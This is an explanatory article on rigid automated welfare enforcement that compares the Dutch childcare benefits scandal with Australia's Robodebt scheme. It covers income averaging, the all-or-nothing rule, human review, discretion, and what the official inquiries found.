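# Rigid automated enforcement of welfare rules: the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt

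## The two schemes and the idea of discretion

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and Australia's Robodebt scheme, governments used fixed rules to reclaim welfare payments from very large numbers of people, many of whom owed far less than the government demanded, or nothing. Both governments abandoned the practice in late 2019 and have since paid refunds or compensation. The only artificial intelligence involved was a self-learning program that selected Dutch claims for checking. The other rules were written in ordinary code or were part of official practice that staff followed.

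Parents in the Netherlands can claim childcare allowance, which helps pay for registered childcare while they work, study or prepare for a job. From 2005 the Benefits department of the Dutch tax office paid the allowance and decided when to reclaim it. A family could lose the whole year's allowance over an error such as a missing signature or a partly unpaid fee, under what became known as the all-or-nothing approach. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives, the largest allowances generally went to the parents with the lowest incomes, who therefore faced the largest repayment demands. The Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, records in its *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021) that some families had received about €30,000 a year and had to repay several years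 of it. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair on 15 January 2021, as DW reported in *Dutch government resigns over child benefits scandal* (2021).

Robodebt is the popular name for a debt-recovery programme run by Australia's Department of Human Services, the federal department that ran the Centrelink benefit offices. It covered people who were receiving income support or had received it years before. The department compared the income they had declared with what their employers had told the tax office. If a person did not explain a gap, the department spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in question (income averaging) and billed the person for any benefit that the average suggested they should not have received. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 unfounded debts against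 526,000 people. On 19 November 2019, the responsible minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts on averaged tax data alone.

The main dates come from the two countries' inquiries, the Venice Commission and Carney:

| Year | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Childcare allowance begins | |
| 2013 | Tax office forms a special anti-fraud team | |
| 2015 | | Cabinet approves the scheme; pilots begin |
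| 2016 | | Full online phase begins in September |
| 2017 | National Ombudsman criticises the treatment of 232 families | Commonwealth Ombudsman reports without questioning the scheme's legality |
| 2019 | Highest administrative court abandons the all-or-nothing approach in October; cabinet ends it in December | Minister ends debts based on averaging alone in November |
| 2020 | First parliamentary inquiry reports in December | Government announces refunds and settles a class action |
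| 2021 | Government resigns in January | |
| 2023 | | Royal commission reports in July |
| 2024 | Second parliamentary inquiry reports in February | |
| 2026 | | Federal Court approves a further A$475 million in compensation in June |

### How a benefit becomes a debt

A means-tested benefit depends on the claimant's income, so the agency needs to know that income to work out the right amount. But a family that needs help with this month's bills cannot wait until its income for the year is known. The Netherlands therefore pays a monthly advance based on an estimate for the year and settles the difference afterwards. Australia tests the income that recipients declare each fortnight, so that someone who earns little or nothing in a fortnight gets help in that fortnight.

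Both designs overpay honest people. *Toeslagen terugbetalen* (2019), a study by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), gives ordinary reasons, such as higher earnings, a child leaving daycare or a marriage. In the benefit years 2012 to 2017, the tax office lowered the entitlement of 46 per cent of recipients in an average year, and 74 per cent of all recipients had at least one reduction over the period. Those figures cover all four Dutch allowances (for rent, healthcare and children as well as childcare). A reduction does not create a debt if the office can adjust the remaining monthly payments in time, but often it could not. Households learned 15 million times after the end of a benefit year that they had to repay money, and in about 3.8 million of those cases they learned two to four years late.

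In Australia the problem was more with reporting. The royal commission that investigated Robodebt noted in its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), that recipients' earnings were often irregular and their pay periods did not always match Centrelink's fortnights, so inaccuracies could be hard to avoid. The evidence before the commission was that there was very little actual fraud. Dutch law also made claimants responsible for the accuracy of their own figures. The second parliamentary inquiry, in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024) (roughly, "blind to people and the law"), concluded that flawed legislation had erased the distinction between deliberate fraud and a mistake.

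The state has stronger powers to collect debts than a private creditor has. A Dutch household has six weeks to pay, or it can ask for instalments over at most 24 months. If it does neither, the office sends a reminder and can deduct the sum from the household's other allowances or tax credits. It then issues a formal demand with costs, followed by a writ and compulsory collection. Most people do not reach that stage. Half of the households that the Algemene Rekenkamer studied cleared their debts within six weeks and another third within a year, but more than 555,000 took over two years. In the most severe cases, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' 2020 inquiry, the state could seize a family's car or force the sale of its home. The Australian department deducted Robodebt sums from current benefits and required former recipients to agree to a repayment arrangement. Those who did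 not respond could hear from debt collectors or lose a tax refund.

### Discretion, human review and appeal

Discretion is an official's legal power to depart from or adjust the usual outcome because of a person's circumstances. Human review means that a person with the power to change an adverse decision, such as a demand for money, checks it before it takes effect. An appeal is a challenge the affected person brings after the decision, either inside the agency or before a tribunal or court.

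Suppose a father has received €6,000 in childcare allowance for the year. His daughter attended daycare every week and he paid his share of the fees, but the contract on file lacks a required signature. With human review, an official checks the file before any letter goes out. If she finds that a signed copy arrived a month later and nobody attached it, she cancels the demand. If no signed copy exists but she has discretion, she can accept a late signature or reclaim a small part of the money, because the care took place and the father paid for it. Otherwise she must ask for the full €6,000, however carefully she reads the file. An appeal begins only after the father receives the letter. He has to understand it, find his papers and persuade someone else, perhaps while collection is already under way.

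So a system can have one of these protections without the others. Officials who review a case without discretion can catch factual mistakes but can't prevent harsh results. Where a statute does give them discretion, they won't use it if nobody looks at the file. An appeal happens only if the person complains, and a tribunal that finds the facts afresh may be no freer than the first official to soften the rule. (Australian lawyers call this kind of appeal "merits review", which is easy to confuse with human review.) The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked for something close to all three protections: that staff consider each person's circumstances before starting recovery, that people get ample opportunity to challenge a debt before it goes to collection, and that collection stop during a dispute unless the law expressly allows it.

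Legislators often write discretion into a law as a hardship clause, which lets officials depart from the rules in extreme cases. In 2004 the advisory arm of the Dutch Council of State, which comments on draft laws, recommended a general hardship clause for the act that would govern the allowances. The cabinet refused, in effect because the Benefits department had so many payments to make that it should "operate like a machine". The Venice Commission notes that a body representing the judges was worried that a hardship clause could lead to frequent appeals. Both concerns had some basis, since more than six million households a year receive a Dutch allowance and every exception takes time to handle. But hard cases still arose, and they still did harm. Van Nispen (2024), who chaired the second inquiry, said in presenting its findings that the act had put large financial risks on ordinary people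 while giving officials no hardship clause.

### Rules that catch too much

The father's case is hard because the signature rule is over-inclusive, meaning that its wording covers cases that its purpose does not. The purpose is presumably to stop claims for childcare that never happened, and his daughter did receive childcare. Legislators can try to narrow the wording, but they cannot foresee every innocent way of breaking a rule, and each new exception makes the rule longer and easier to get wrong. They can also leave the rule alone and accept some bad results in exchange for speed and equal treatment, which is sensible enough when the penalty is a few euros. A third option is discretion, which keeps the rule but lets someone who knows the facts set it aside where applying it would clearly not serve its purpose.

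Discretion has drawbacks, since two officials may treat the same case differently and careful decisions are slow. How much discretion a system needs depends on how often the rule gives the wrong result and what happens to people when it does. The case for it is strong when people can lose a year's allowance or more. The agency does not have to be the only body with this power. The chair of the first Dutch inquiry, van Dam (2020), told parliament in *Toespraak Chris van Dam bij de presentatie van het verslag* that where the legislature makes rules for everyone, judges have the task of protecting the individual against too harsh an application.

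Discretion would have done less for many of the people Robodebt reached. Australian law already had a sensible rule, which was to assess what a person had earned in each fortnight, but the department used an average instead. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the royal commission, explained on the policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging in effect assumed stable earnings throughout the year. That is unlikely to hold for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, whose academic year does not coincide with the tax year. Someone billed on that assumption may have been asked for money they did not legally owe. In that case, the person needs somebody to check their payslips rather than to be lenient.

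### Four things a computer can take over

Enforcing a benefit rule involves selecting a case, calculating the debt, deciding the consequence and collecting the money. An agency can automate any of these steps and leave the rest to people, and each step carries different risks. An honest claimant who is wrongly selected may face only a delay and some paperwork, provided that a person then examines the file with an open mind. A wrong calculation produces a false debt. The decision about the consequence can turn a small shortfall into the loss of a year's allowance, or into an accusation and a penalty. Automatic collection can take the money before anyone has heard the claimant's objection.

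The Dutch tax office automated much of the routine calculation. It also automated part of the selection of claims for checking, using a risk classification model to score them. Staff checked the selected claims by hand and applied the all-or-nothing approach, which was official practice.

The Australian department automated the selection of cases, the calculation of debts and, in the online phase, the decision to raise a debt. It collected debts through benefit deductions, debt collectors and tax refunds.

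The word "automated" therefore covers different things in the two countries. Computers had been comparing Australian tax and benefit records for years before Robodebt, and Carney describes the scheme as little more than the full automation of that older process, achieved by withdrawing human investigation. In a passage quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023), the royal commission wrote that the online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". People did look at the Dutch files, but van Dam still called the result a mass process without room for the individual case, which suggests that an official bound to a fixed practice can be about as rigid as a program. Determining whether the software or the rule caused the harm requires evidence from outside the two scandals as well as from within them.

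### What the evidence can show

Most of this account comes from inquiries. The Australian royal commission heard 115 witnesses and received more than 958,000 documents from the government, which makes it a strong source on who knew what and when, though a weaker one on what would have happened under a different design. Terms of reference also limit what an inquiry covers. The 2020 Dutch committee concentrated on ministers and top officials from 2013 onwards. Its task did not include the use of nationality in selecting claims or the conduct of parliament, both of which the 2024 inquiry examined.

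Courts settle what the law allowed, but only in disputes that someone brings, and they can later reverse themselves. The highest Dutch administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing approach for years before it changed its mind. Estimates of how many people were affected have to come from official records and surveys. Records contain only what an agency chose to include, so they can miss someone who paid a false debt without protest. Surveys can reach that person, but their results depend on who answers. Audits can combine scattered records. The Algemene Rekenkamer did this for some seven million households, whereas the government's own figures had counted separate repayment demands and could not show how many went to the same family.

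Comparing other automated enforcement systems helps to show whether the same faults recur under different laws and software, but too much else varies between them to isolate a single cause. Researchers can isolate one in an experiment by giving people computer advice that is sometimes wrong and counting how often they notice the errors, but volunteers in a short study have no backlog to clear or savings target to meet. Researchers can also use legal analysis to assess safeguards that have not yet been tested in a scandal. Carney imagines a future programme with every feature of Robodebt except its illegality, and asks whether Australia's reformed institutions would stop it. He thinks a person could now get a wrong decision corrected, but he is much less confident that anyone would stop the programme.

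## What the Australian inquiries found

The fullest account of how Robodebt worked comes from the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by Catherine Holmes. She issued 200 notices to give information and 180 to produce documents, and held 303 hours of hearings. The commission's report, *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, relies more on documents than on witnesses. It quotes emails and briefs at length because direct evidence of what happened was, in Holmes's words, "so lacking". Many of her findings about what officials knew are therefore inferences from what they wrote and received.

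The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 while it was running. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later investigated six people whom Holmes had referred to it.

### Reviews before Robodebt

Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people declared with their employers' reports to the tax office, which cover a financial year from July to June. A gap between the two can have innocent explanations, so the department treated it only as a reason to look further. According to the commission's overview in the Tasmanian Times, the department picked the files with the largest gaps and the strongest signs of overpayment, about 20,000 a year, and gave them to compliance officers.

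An officer read the file and contacted the person to see whether there was an easy explanation. If there wasn't, the officer used the department's legal powers to make the employer supply more detailed pay records. The department raised a debt only after that, if at all.

Officers sometimes averaged a person's income even then. But according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they did so fairly rarely, usually with the recipient's agreement and other information suggesting that the result would be reliable. If someone confirmed that they had worked the same shifts at the same wage all year, dividing their annual pay by 26 would give the right figure for each fortnight. Social security law also permits averaging in a few specific situations.

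### From data match to debt

The government announced Robodebt in the May 2015 budget as part of a package that it expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through this measure. It planned to work through 866,857 possible overpayments from the financial years 2010–11 to 2012–13, and later added the years up to 2017–18.

Each year from 2015 to 2019, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, Human Services began the process by sending the tax office a list of people who had received a payment in a given year or owed the department money, along with their partners. The tax office added the employers' figures and sent the list back. Elea Wurth, a Deloitte partner whom the commission engaged to examine the data matching, found that Human Services had also kept records of old matches that its own 2004 protocol required it to destroy. It had used them to find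 the discrepancies it now proposed to pursue.

The department then wrote to each person with a discrepancy and directed them to a website. The wording ("You need to tell us") suggested a legal duty to reply, although the department had not issued the letters under any provision that creates one. Staff left out the compliance division's phone number so that people would have to respond online, and compliance officers had instructions to send callers to the website too. The letters went to the postal address or online government account on file, which a former recipient might have stopped using years before.

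People who did log on saw the employer's name, their total pay and a period of employment. Employers only had to give that period as a financial year, so someone who had worked for four months might see a full year. People could correct the record by supplying details of what they had earned and when, but some confirmed it because the total was right. Nobody had warned them that the department would then average that total, so confirming it could lead to the same debt as not replying.

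If the person had confirmed the total, had not replied or had not explained the gap, the software averaged the employer's figure over the stated period, with some rules for varied circumstances. If the average for a fortnight was high enough to reduce that fortnight's benefit, the software counted the difference as an overpayment. The department then issued a debt notice that did not explain the calculation. It also routinely added a 10 per cent penalty, which officials called a "recovery fee". The law allowed a penalty only if the person had failed to report a change in income, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had considered whether an average could prove such a failure.

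Collection was also largely automatic. The commission's report, as quoted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, describes how current recipients had 28 days to agree to a repayment plan before the department automatically began withholding part of their benefit. The department's computers also generated the vast majority of its garnishee notices, which order a bank or the tax office to hand over a debtor's money. Private debt collectors earned a commission on what they recovered, and some people first learned of their debt from a collector.

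### How averaging creates a false debt

Suppose a student receives a benefit of A$560 a fortnight for 13 fortnights while she studies and earns nothing. She then stops claiming and works for 13 fortnights at A$2,000 a fortnight. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight (the real rates were more complicated). She correctly declared no earnings while on benefit, so she owes nothing.

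Her employer reports A$26,000 to the tax office and gives the whole financial year as the period. Human Services has a record of no declared earnings. The data match therefore shows a gap of A$26,000, even though everything she declared was correct. If she doesn't respond, or confirms the total, the calculation runs as follows:

- Average income: A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000 per fortnight
- Supposed overpayment: 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$100) = A$450 per fortnight
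- False debt: 13 × A$450 = A$5,850

With the penalty, the department would demand A$6,435, nearly 90 per cent of the A$7,280 she received in total benefit.

Another student claims for the same 13 fortnights but earns A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year and declares none of it. His employer also reports A$26,000, but he does owe A$5,850. The two students look identical in the department's data, so no calculation on the annual total can tell them apart, though a payslip or a start date could. If the woman's employer had given the exact dates she worked, the software would have spread her pay over only those 13 fortnights and found no debt.

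Human Services had evidence before the scheme began that averaging hardly ever produced the right amount. Its 2014 analysis, which the Attorney-General's Department cites from the commission's report, compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones. Just over 95 per cent of the averaged debts were different. That figure includes small differences and does not show how many people owed nothing.

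### More cases and a reversed burden of proof

The department trialled the online system on a limited group from July 2016, with about 1,000 recipients in the last stage. From September it sent 20,000 notifications a week, opening about as many cases in a week as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. Information Age's *crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* reports that this was the department's aim. The comparison exaggerates the growth in the department's work, because a letter takes far less effort than a full review, but the number of people contacted did increase sharply. By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system.

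The new cases were also weaker on average than the old ones. Officers had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most suspicious files from each of the earlier years, and the commission thought those had probably yielded most of the money. The budget proposal was nevertheless based on the assumption that hundreds of thousands of remaining discrepancies meant large sums to collect. Many of those discrepancies could have come from people like the student in the example, who had left benefits for a job.

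Robodebt shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient. The department previously had to obtain pay records before it claimed a debt, but now recipients had to disprove a figure that neither they nor their employer had confirmed. The earnings in question could be five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business or refused to help, and some people did not want to ask a former boss for records because it would reveal that they had been on welfare.

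The department had the power to demand those records from employers, but the people it was asking did not. Shifting the burden to them therefore made it more likely that the evidence would never be found. The department did this largely because it saved a great deal of work. The commission described minimal contact with staff as vital to the savings the government expected.

### Warnings before the launch

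Human Services ran the payments, but a separate department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy and law. When Human Services raised the idea in 2014, Social Services asked its in-house lawyers, who replied that a debt calculated by averaging "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", because the law based benefits on what a person had actually earned or received in each fortnight. Policy staff gave similar advice and added that the amount of the debt might be wrong. In January 2015 a Social Services official again advised strongly against the plan.

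Human Services officials thought a section on averaging in the Social Security Act allowed the plan. But that section applied only in circumstances it specified, and the commission called their reading a complete misunderstanding. The officials were not lawyers, and the commission accepted that there was no evidence they knew in 2014 that the plan was unlawful. It was more critical of the period after Social Services had explained the problem.

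In February 2015 Human Services sent the ministers a brief known as the Executive Minute. Officials had removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing", but the brief still said the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then minister for social services and later prime minister, signed it on 20 February. Within two weeks Human Services had drafted a cabinet proposal that required no legislation and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income or calculated overpayments. A cabinet committee approved it on 25 March.

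The commission did not believe that the plan had changed in those weeks. The number of reviews was the same, and the expected savings had fallen only slightly, from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. It concluded that cabinet members who did not know the history were likely to be misled. Morrison testified that officials had told him averaging was an established practice, but the commission rejected this testimony as untrue. It found that he had allowed cabinet to be misled by failing to ask why legislation was no longer needed. An honest request for legislation would have been awkward because it would have meant asking parliament to change the basis on which people had received their benefits years earlier.

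Human Services then tested the process by hand while it built the online system. In two rounds in May and June 2015, of 1,000 and 1,600 recipients, about 60 per cent of people did not respond, far more than the budget had assumed. Because the department used averaging when people did not respond, the commission reasoned that the same share of reviews at full scale would end in debts that were probably wrong. Officials drafted a brief on the results for Kathryn Campbell, the head of the department, but a senior manager stopped it. The commission could not establish whether Campbell learned of the results another way. By then, a larger manual programme had started on 1 July 2015, and it greatly increased the use of averaging.

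Some staff who worked on the cases saw the problem. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, worried that the process did not gather the information needed to investigate a discrepancy. She raised this with her supervisor and an internal help desk in early 2016, then with more senior managers, and in January 2017 with Campbell. The commission found that Campbell did not engage with what Taylor wrote.

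Another Centrelink worker went to a journalist the same month. A departmental summary of this person's complaints lists earnings the system had counted twice, income it should have ignored, wrong figures for the benefit already paid and penalties that should not have applied. The worker also complained that officers were "not allowed to check the results of the automated system against evidence previously provided". If this was true, staff could not consult evidence the department already held, even when it showed that a debt was wrong. The department publicly dismissed the worker's claims as incorrect, but it was also preparing to add a manual check, which the commission took as tacit confirmation that some of the claims were valid.

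Haste made matters worse. The department launched the full system without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual programme, and it had put off testing the screens with users until 2017. The software sometimes deleted income that people had declared. It could also count the same wages twice when it failed to recognise two versions of an employer's name as the same employer. The website occasionally crashed, and both recipients and compliance officers struggled with it. More time might have fixed all of this, but it would not have helped the student in the example, whose debt of A$5,850 came from software working as designed.

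### What the department restored in 2017

By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare charities, had written to the human services minister, Alan Tudge. Tudge had the department restore a manual step before it calculated a debt by averaging. In February the department renamed the programme, and until August it stopped applying averages to people who had received a first letter but had not finished the review. It also hired large numbers of temporary staff to answer enquiries, having planned for almost everything to happen online. It introduced another version of the programme in October 2018.

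The Attorney-General's Department and the overview in the Tasmanian Times give enough detail to compare the stages:

| Stage | What staff did before a debt | Use of averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews before 2015 | Checked the file and sought pay records | Seldom, usually by agreement |
| Manual programme, from July 2015 | Ran the new process by hand, relying on tax data if nobody replied | Much greater than before |
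| Online system, from July 2016 | Nothing in most cases | 76 per cent of people by January 2017 |
| Later versions, from February 2017 | Carried out a manual step before averaging and answered calls | About 52 to 66 per cent of debts from mid-2017 |

The changes helped some people. In the second half of 2016, about 20 per cent of those who received a first letter ended up without a debt once the review was complete. Under the version that began in February 2017, the figure was about 48 per cent. Better contact with staff may explain much of the increase, although the department could also have been selecting different cases.

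Yet averaging still played a part in more than half of the debts. The restored staff worked under the same rule, so they got the same result as the computer when they divided an annual total by 26. The extra step could have worked as human review only if officers had looked for pay records and dropped the debt when there were none. The commission accepted that Tudge partly wanted to improve the system, but found that he also wanted to repair its image and was not open to changing its fundamental features. When the Council of Social Service complained about averaging, the reversed burden of proof and various practical problems, he dealt only with the practical problems.

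### The findings on automation

The commission devoted chapter 17 of its report to automated decisions. CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal* quotes the report as saying that debts based on incorrect or wrongly applied data "were issued with no review". The commission also criticised how the program handled unusual cases. According to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission described the software as "extremely rigid" because it could take only the actions its rules defined until a person changed them. An officer who saw 13 fortnights of student payments and then nothing might guess that the student had found a job, but the program could act on that possibility only if someone had written a rule for it.

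From this the commission concluded that the automation, by "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". It did not call automation the only cause, and in the same chapter it also criticised careless design and the suppression of staff concerns. It recommended a consistent legal framework and an auditing body for automated decisions, and warned that future programs using artificial intelligence could do more damage because they would work faster and their errors would be harder to trace.

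The documents bearing on the "key factor" claim show clearly how a false debt arose. A reader can trace a case from the data match to the debt notice and see where an officer would once have asked for a payslip. The emails also show what particular people had read by particular dates, which rules out some excuses.

The inquiries are less useful for deciding how much of the harm came from the software, because Human Services changed several things at once. It relied on unconfirmed tax data, shifted the burden of proof to recipients, averaged income by default, removed officers from most cases and reviewed more past years. The commission could not test each change separately. To isolate the effect of losing human review, it would have needed a group of similar cases handled by officers with enough time and freedom to investigate.

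The scheme's own history offers the closest thing to such a comparison. Averaging increased dramatically under the 2015 programme, which staff ran by hand, and it continued after staff returned in 2017. This suggests that the decision to stop gathering evidence did more harm than the decision to automate the calculations. But neither period was a clean test, because the staff worked in a department that measured success by the number of reviews and the savings they produced. Officers also could not have investigated 20,000 new cases a week without an enormous increase in their numbers, so automation made it possible to use an unlawful method on that scale, even if it did not make the method unlawful.

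Testimony also has weaknesses. Several officials told the commission that they could not recall important decisions, and it often had to choose between two people's accounts of the same meeting. It also warned that the frontline staff who gave evidence might not be typical of their colleagues. The commission could be more certain that warnings existed than that everyone who worked on the scheme agreed with them.

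### The Ombudsman's 2017 investigation

In early 2017 the Ombudsman investigated the scheme on his own initiative, including whether it complied with the law. His staff met officials from both departments on 16 January. The officials from Social Services knew about the 2014 legal advice but did not mention it. Two days later their department asked one of the lawyers behind that advice for a new opinion. She wrote that the government could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a person had supplied no information. She cited no legislation or case. The commission found that her advice was wrong and that pressure from a colleague had influenced it.

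On 19 February the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for the legal basis of averaging. The department sent the new advice but withheld the advice from 2014. Human Services had separately given the Ombudsman the 2015 Executive Minute, which referred to legislation, and his staff asked what had changed since then. On 1 March Social Services handed over the 2014 advice. It said that Human Services had responded to the legal concerns by adjusting the process so that people now had a chance to correct the tax data, but the proposal had included that chance from the beginning.

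The Ombudsman reported in April 2017. He criticised the department's planning and communication and described numerous technical problems, but he was satisfied that the system raised accurate debts "based on the available information". The software did apply its rules correctly, and A$5,850 is the right answer for the student in the example if the only available information is an annual total. The main problem was that the rules were unlawful, which checking the software against them could not reveal. The Ombudsman concluded that the rules reflected the legislation, relying heavily on a letter that the head of Social Services had signed without checking.

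The commission blamed the two departments for deceiving the Ombudsman and believed they had thwarted one of the best chances to end the scheme. It also criticised the Ombudsman. It thought the new advice and the explanation were weak, and noted that Human Services employees had contributed a good deal to his report. For the next two years ministers and officials cited that report as proof that Robodebt was lawful.

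The Ombudsman returned to the question in February 2019, when his draft report on whether the department had carried out his recommendations included a section on legality. Renée Leon, who had replaced Campbell as head of Human Services, told him in March that the legal position was "not uncertain" and that the section could prejudice a court case then in progress. The Ombudsman removed it. Two weeks later, government lawyers advised her department that averaging could not establish the debt in that case. Leon did not correct what she had told the Ombudsman, and the commission found her statement misleading. The scheme lasted until November, when the department stopped using averaging as the sole proof of a debt, shortly before conceding another Federal Court case.

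### The anti-corruption findings

In a sealed chapter of her report, Holmes named the six people she referred. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) gives the results of an investigation that began in April 2025 and drew on interviews and private hearings with more than 40 witnesses. A deputy commissioner led the investigation because the commissioner had a conflict of interest involving one of the six. The investigators looked at particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and did not re-examine the whole scheme.

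They found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services in 2015 while the departments were preparing the cabinet proposal. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Holmes had also criticised both over these events, though she had concluded that Withnell set out to mislead cabinet.

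The investigators found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct. They were Morrison, Campbell, the Human Services chief counsel Annette Musolino and a senior Social Services official, Catherine Halbert. This does not overturn the royal commission's criticism of how they did their jobs, since an official can fail to ask an obvious question without being corrupt. The two bodies' findings on Halbert are harder to reconcile. According to the summary by the Attorney-General's Department, the royal commission was satisfied that her behaviour, like Wilson's, "was designed to, and did, mislead the Ombudsman". The later investigation found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct but Halbert had not.

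The National Anti-Corruption Commission's investigators had to be satisfied on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the conduct was more likely than not to have occurred, whereas a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors. Some of the most important admissions came out during its own investigation and would be inadmissible in a criminal court. It made no recommendations, because the government had already acted on the royal commission's proposals about the budget process and how agencies respond to the Ombudsman.

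## What the Dutch inquiries found

Dutch staff read the files of parents they suspected, often in minute detail, whereas Robodebt took staff out of most cases. The Dutch staff then demanded that parents repay one or more years of allowance over faults that might have nothing to do with whether a child had attended daycare. The National Ombudsman examined the cases of one group of these parents in 2017. Three inquiries followed, led by the former minister Piet Hein Donner (2019 to 2020), van Dam (2020) and van Nispen (2024).

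### How the allowance worked

Many of the disputed cases involved childminders, who usually look after other people's children in their own homes. *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (Van den Berg, Alhadjri and Mulder, 2017), a report written for the Ombudsman, describes the arrangement. The parent signs a contract with a childminding agency and pays it, and the agency passes the fee on to the childminder. The allowance covers a share of the cost that depends on household income, and the parent must pay the rest.

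According to *Werkinstructie bepalen Opzet of Grove Schuld (OGS) (TG304)* (2017), a staff instruction from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax office, the Benefits department set the advance each November from details the parent had supplied and paid the first of twelve instalments in December. Parents had to estimate their income and hours of childcare and report any changes themselves. The department settled the account the following year.

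At that point, a parent had to prove how many hours of care the child had received, what the agency had charged and that she had paid every invoice in full. She depended on the childminder and the agency for much of this paperwork. The allowance also had more conditions than the other three, which made mistakes more likely. Until 2011 the department's computer system was so poor that staff could check claims only after paying them, sometimes five years later.

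### The all-or-nothing approach

Suppose a mother's childcare costs €12,000 a year and her allowance is €10,800, leaving her to pay €1,200. She pays all but €200 of this.

Under the all-or-nothing approach, she has not paid the full cost and therefore has no right to any allowance. The department reclaims €10,800, although she has already spent that money on childcare. A proportional rule would instead pay the allowance on the share of the costs that she can show she paid:

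- Costs paid: €10,800 + €1,000 = €11,800
- Share of the total: €11,800 ÷ €12,000 = 98.33 per cent
- Allowance due: 98.33 per cent of €10,800 = €10,620
- Repayment: €10,800 − €10,620 = €180

The all-or-nothing demand is 60 times as large. In 2014 tax officials suggested the simpler alternative of collecting only the missing contribution (€200 in this example). That would have cancelled the mother's gain from not paying, while the proportional rule would have left her €20 better off, but neither would have ruined the family.

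The department also reclaimed the whole allowance over faults in the paperwork. *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), written answers to parliament from van Nispen's committee, the Parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening, includes missing signatures, a wrong date of birth and an error in the hourly rate among the examples the committee found. Roeland Cooijmans, a former judge in Rotterdam, told the committee of cases in which the fault was a missing address or postcode for the child, although nobody doubted that the child lived at home and had gone to daycare. Under a rule based on the costs paid, parents would not have lost any money over a missing postcode.

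The department adopted this approach in 2009. The Parlementaire ondervragingscommissie Kinderopvangtoeslag's *Ongekend onrecht* (2020), the Dutch original of van Dam's report, describes how the department asked the state advocate, the government's outside lawyer, whether it could cancel the allowance of parents who had paid no contribution. He advised that it could set a lower amount, that a proportional award was possible and that it should judge every case individually. He also thought the strict reading, which allowed cancellation, was arguable in court. The department chose the strict reading because it regarded these parents as fraudsters, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted that reading. The documents do not make clear who made the decision.

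### The CAF 11 case

Pressure to find fraud increased in 2013, after the media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used false addresses to claim rent and healthcare allowances. The tax office set up a team, the Combiteam Aanpak Facilitators (CAF), to pursue people who organised large-scale fraud. The finance ministry also gave the Benefits department €25 million for extra checks, on condition that it earned the sum back every year by paying out less money in error. Managers worked to that target until 2019. According to the summary published by the Dutch House of Representatives, the 2024 inquiry concluded that such arrangements gave agencies a reason to look for more fraud "even where none existed".

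The CAF's targets included childminding agencies, but much of the pressure fell on the agencies' clients. In the CAF 11 case, inspectors made unannounced visits to childminders in November 2013 and often found missing or inconsistent timesheets. In May 2014 they inspected the agency's books and wanted further checks on most of the client files they had sampled. They did not determine whether the parents were entitled to their allowances. After consulting fraud investigators and prosecutors, the tax office concluded that the agency itself had not committed fraud.

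The inspectors who visited the childminders had advised the department to invite each parent to bring in documents, so that staff could judge each claim separately. The department did ask for documents, but only after it had decided to stop paying. The Ombudsman's report gives the sequence:

| Date in 2014 | What the department did |
|---|---|
| 9 July | Entered the end of the allowances in its computer system |
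| 15 July | Told parents that the payments would stop |
| 21 July | Asked parents for proof of their claims |
| 21 August | Formally limited the allowance to January to August |
| 20 October | Told parents they had no right to any allowance for 2014 |
| 21 November | Made that decision formal |

Stopping payment helped create the grounds for the later demand. The mother in the example would have received €900 a month and contributed €100. From September she would have had to pay the full €1,000. If she kept her child in care and could not pay, she would have unpaid invoices for the year, and the department would also reclaim the €7,200 it had paid for January to August. The Council of State later rejected this reasoning. In many actual cases the department also reclaimed the allowances for 2012 or 2013.

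Van den Berg and colleagues found that the department had never given parents who sent in documents a second chance to add what was missing. Its letters did not specify which documents it found missing or inadequate. Parents who tried to reapply from September could not get a new claim accepted. They lodged 390 objections, and the department missed the legal deadline for 41 per cent of them, by an average of eighteen months.

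The Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, judged the action out of proportion to its purpose and thought the department could have prevented wrongful payments in less drastic ways. He recommended an apology and some compensation. He had already criticised the department for making 3,745 families wait three to six months for another allowance while it checked their claims. His investigators relied partly on information from the lawyer who had complained on behalf of some of the parents, but they also put the complaints to the department. The number of families was uncertain because the figure of 232 came from the agency, and the department could neither confirm nor deny it.

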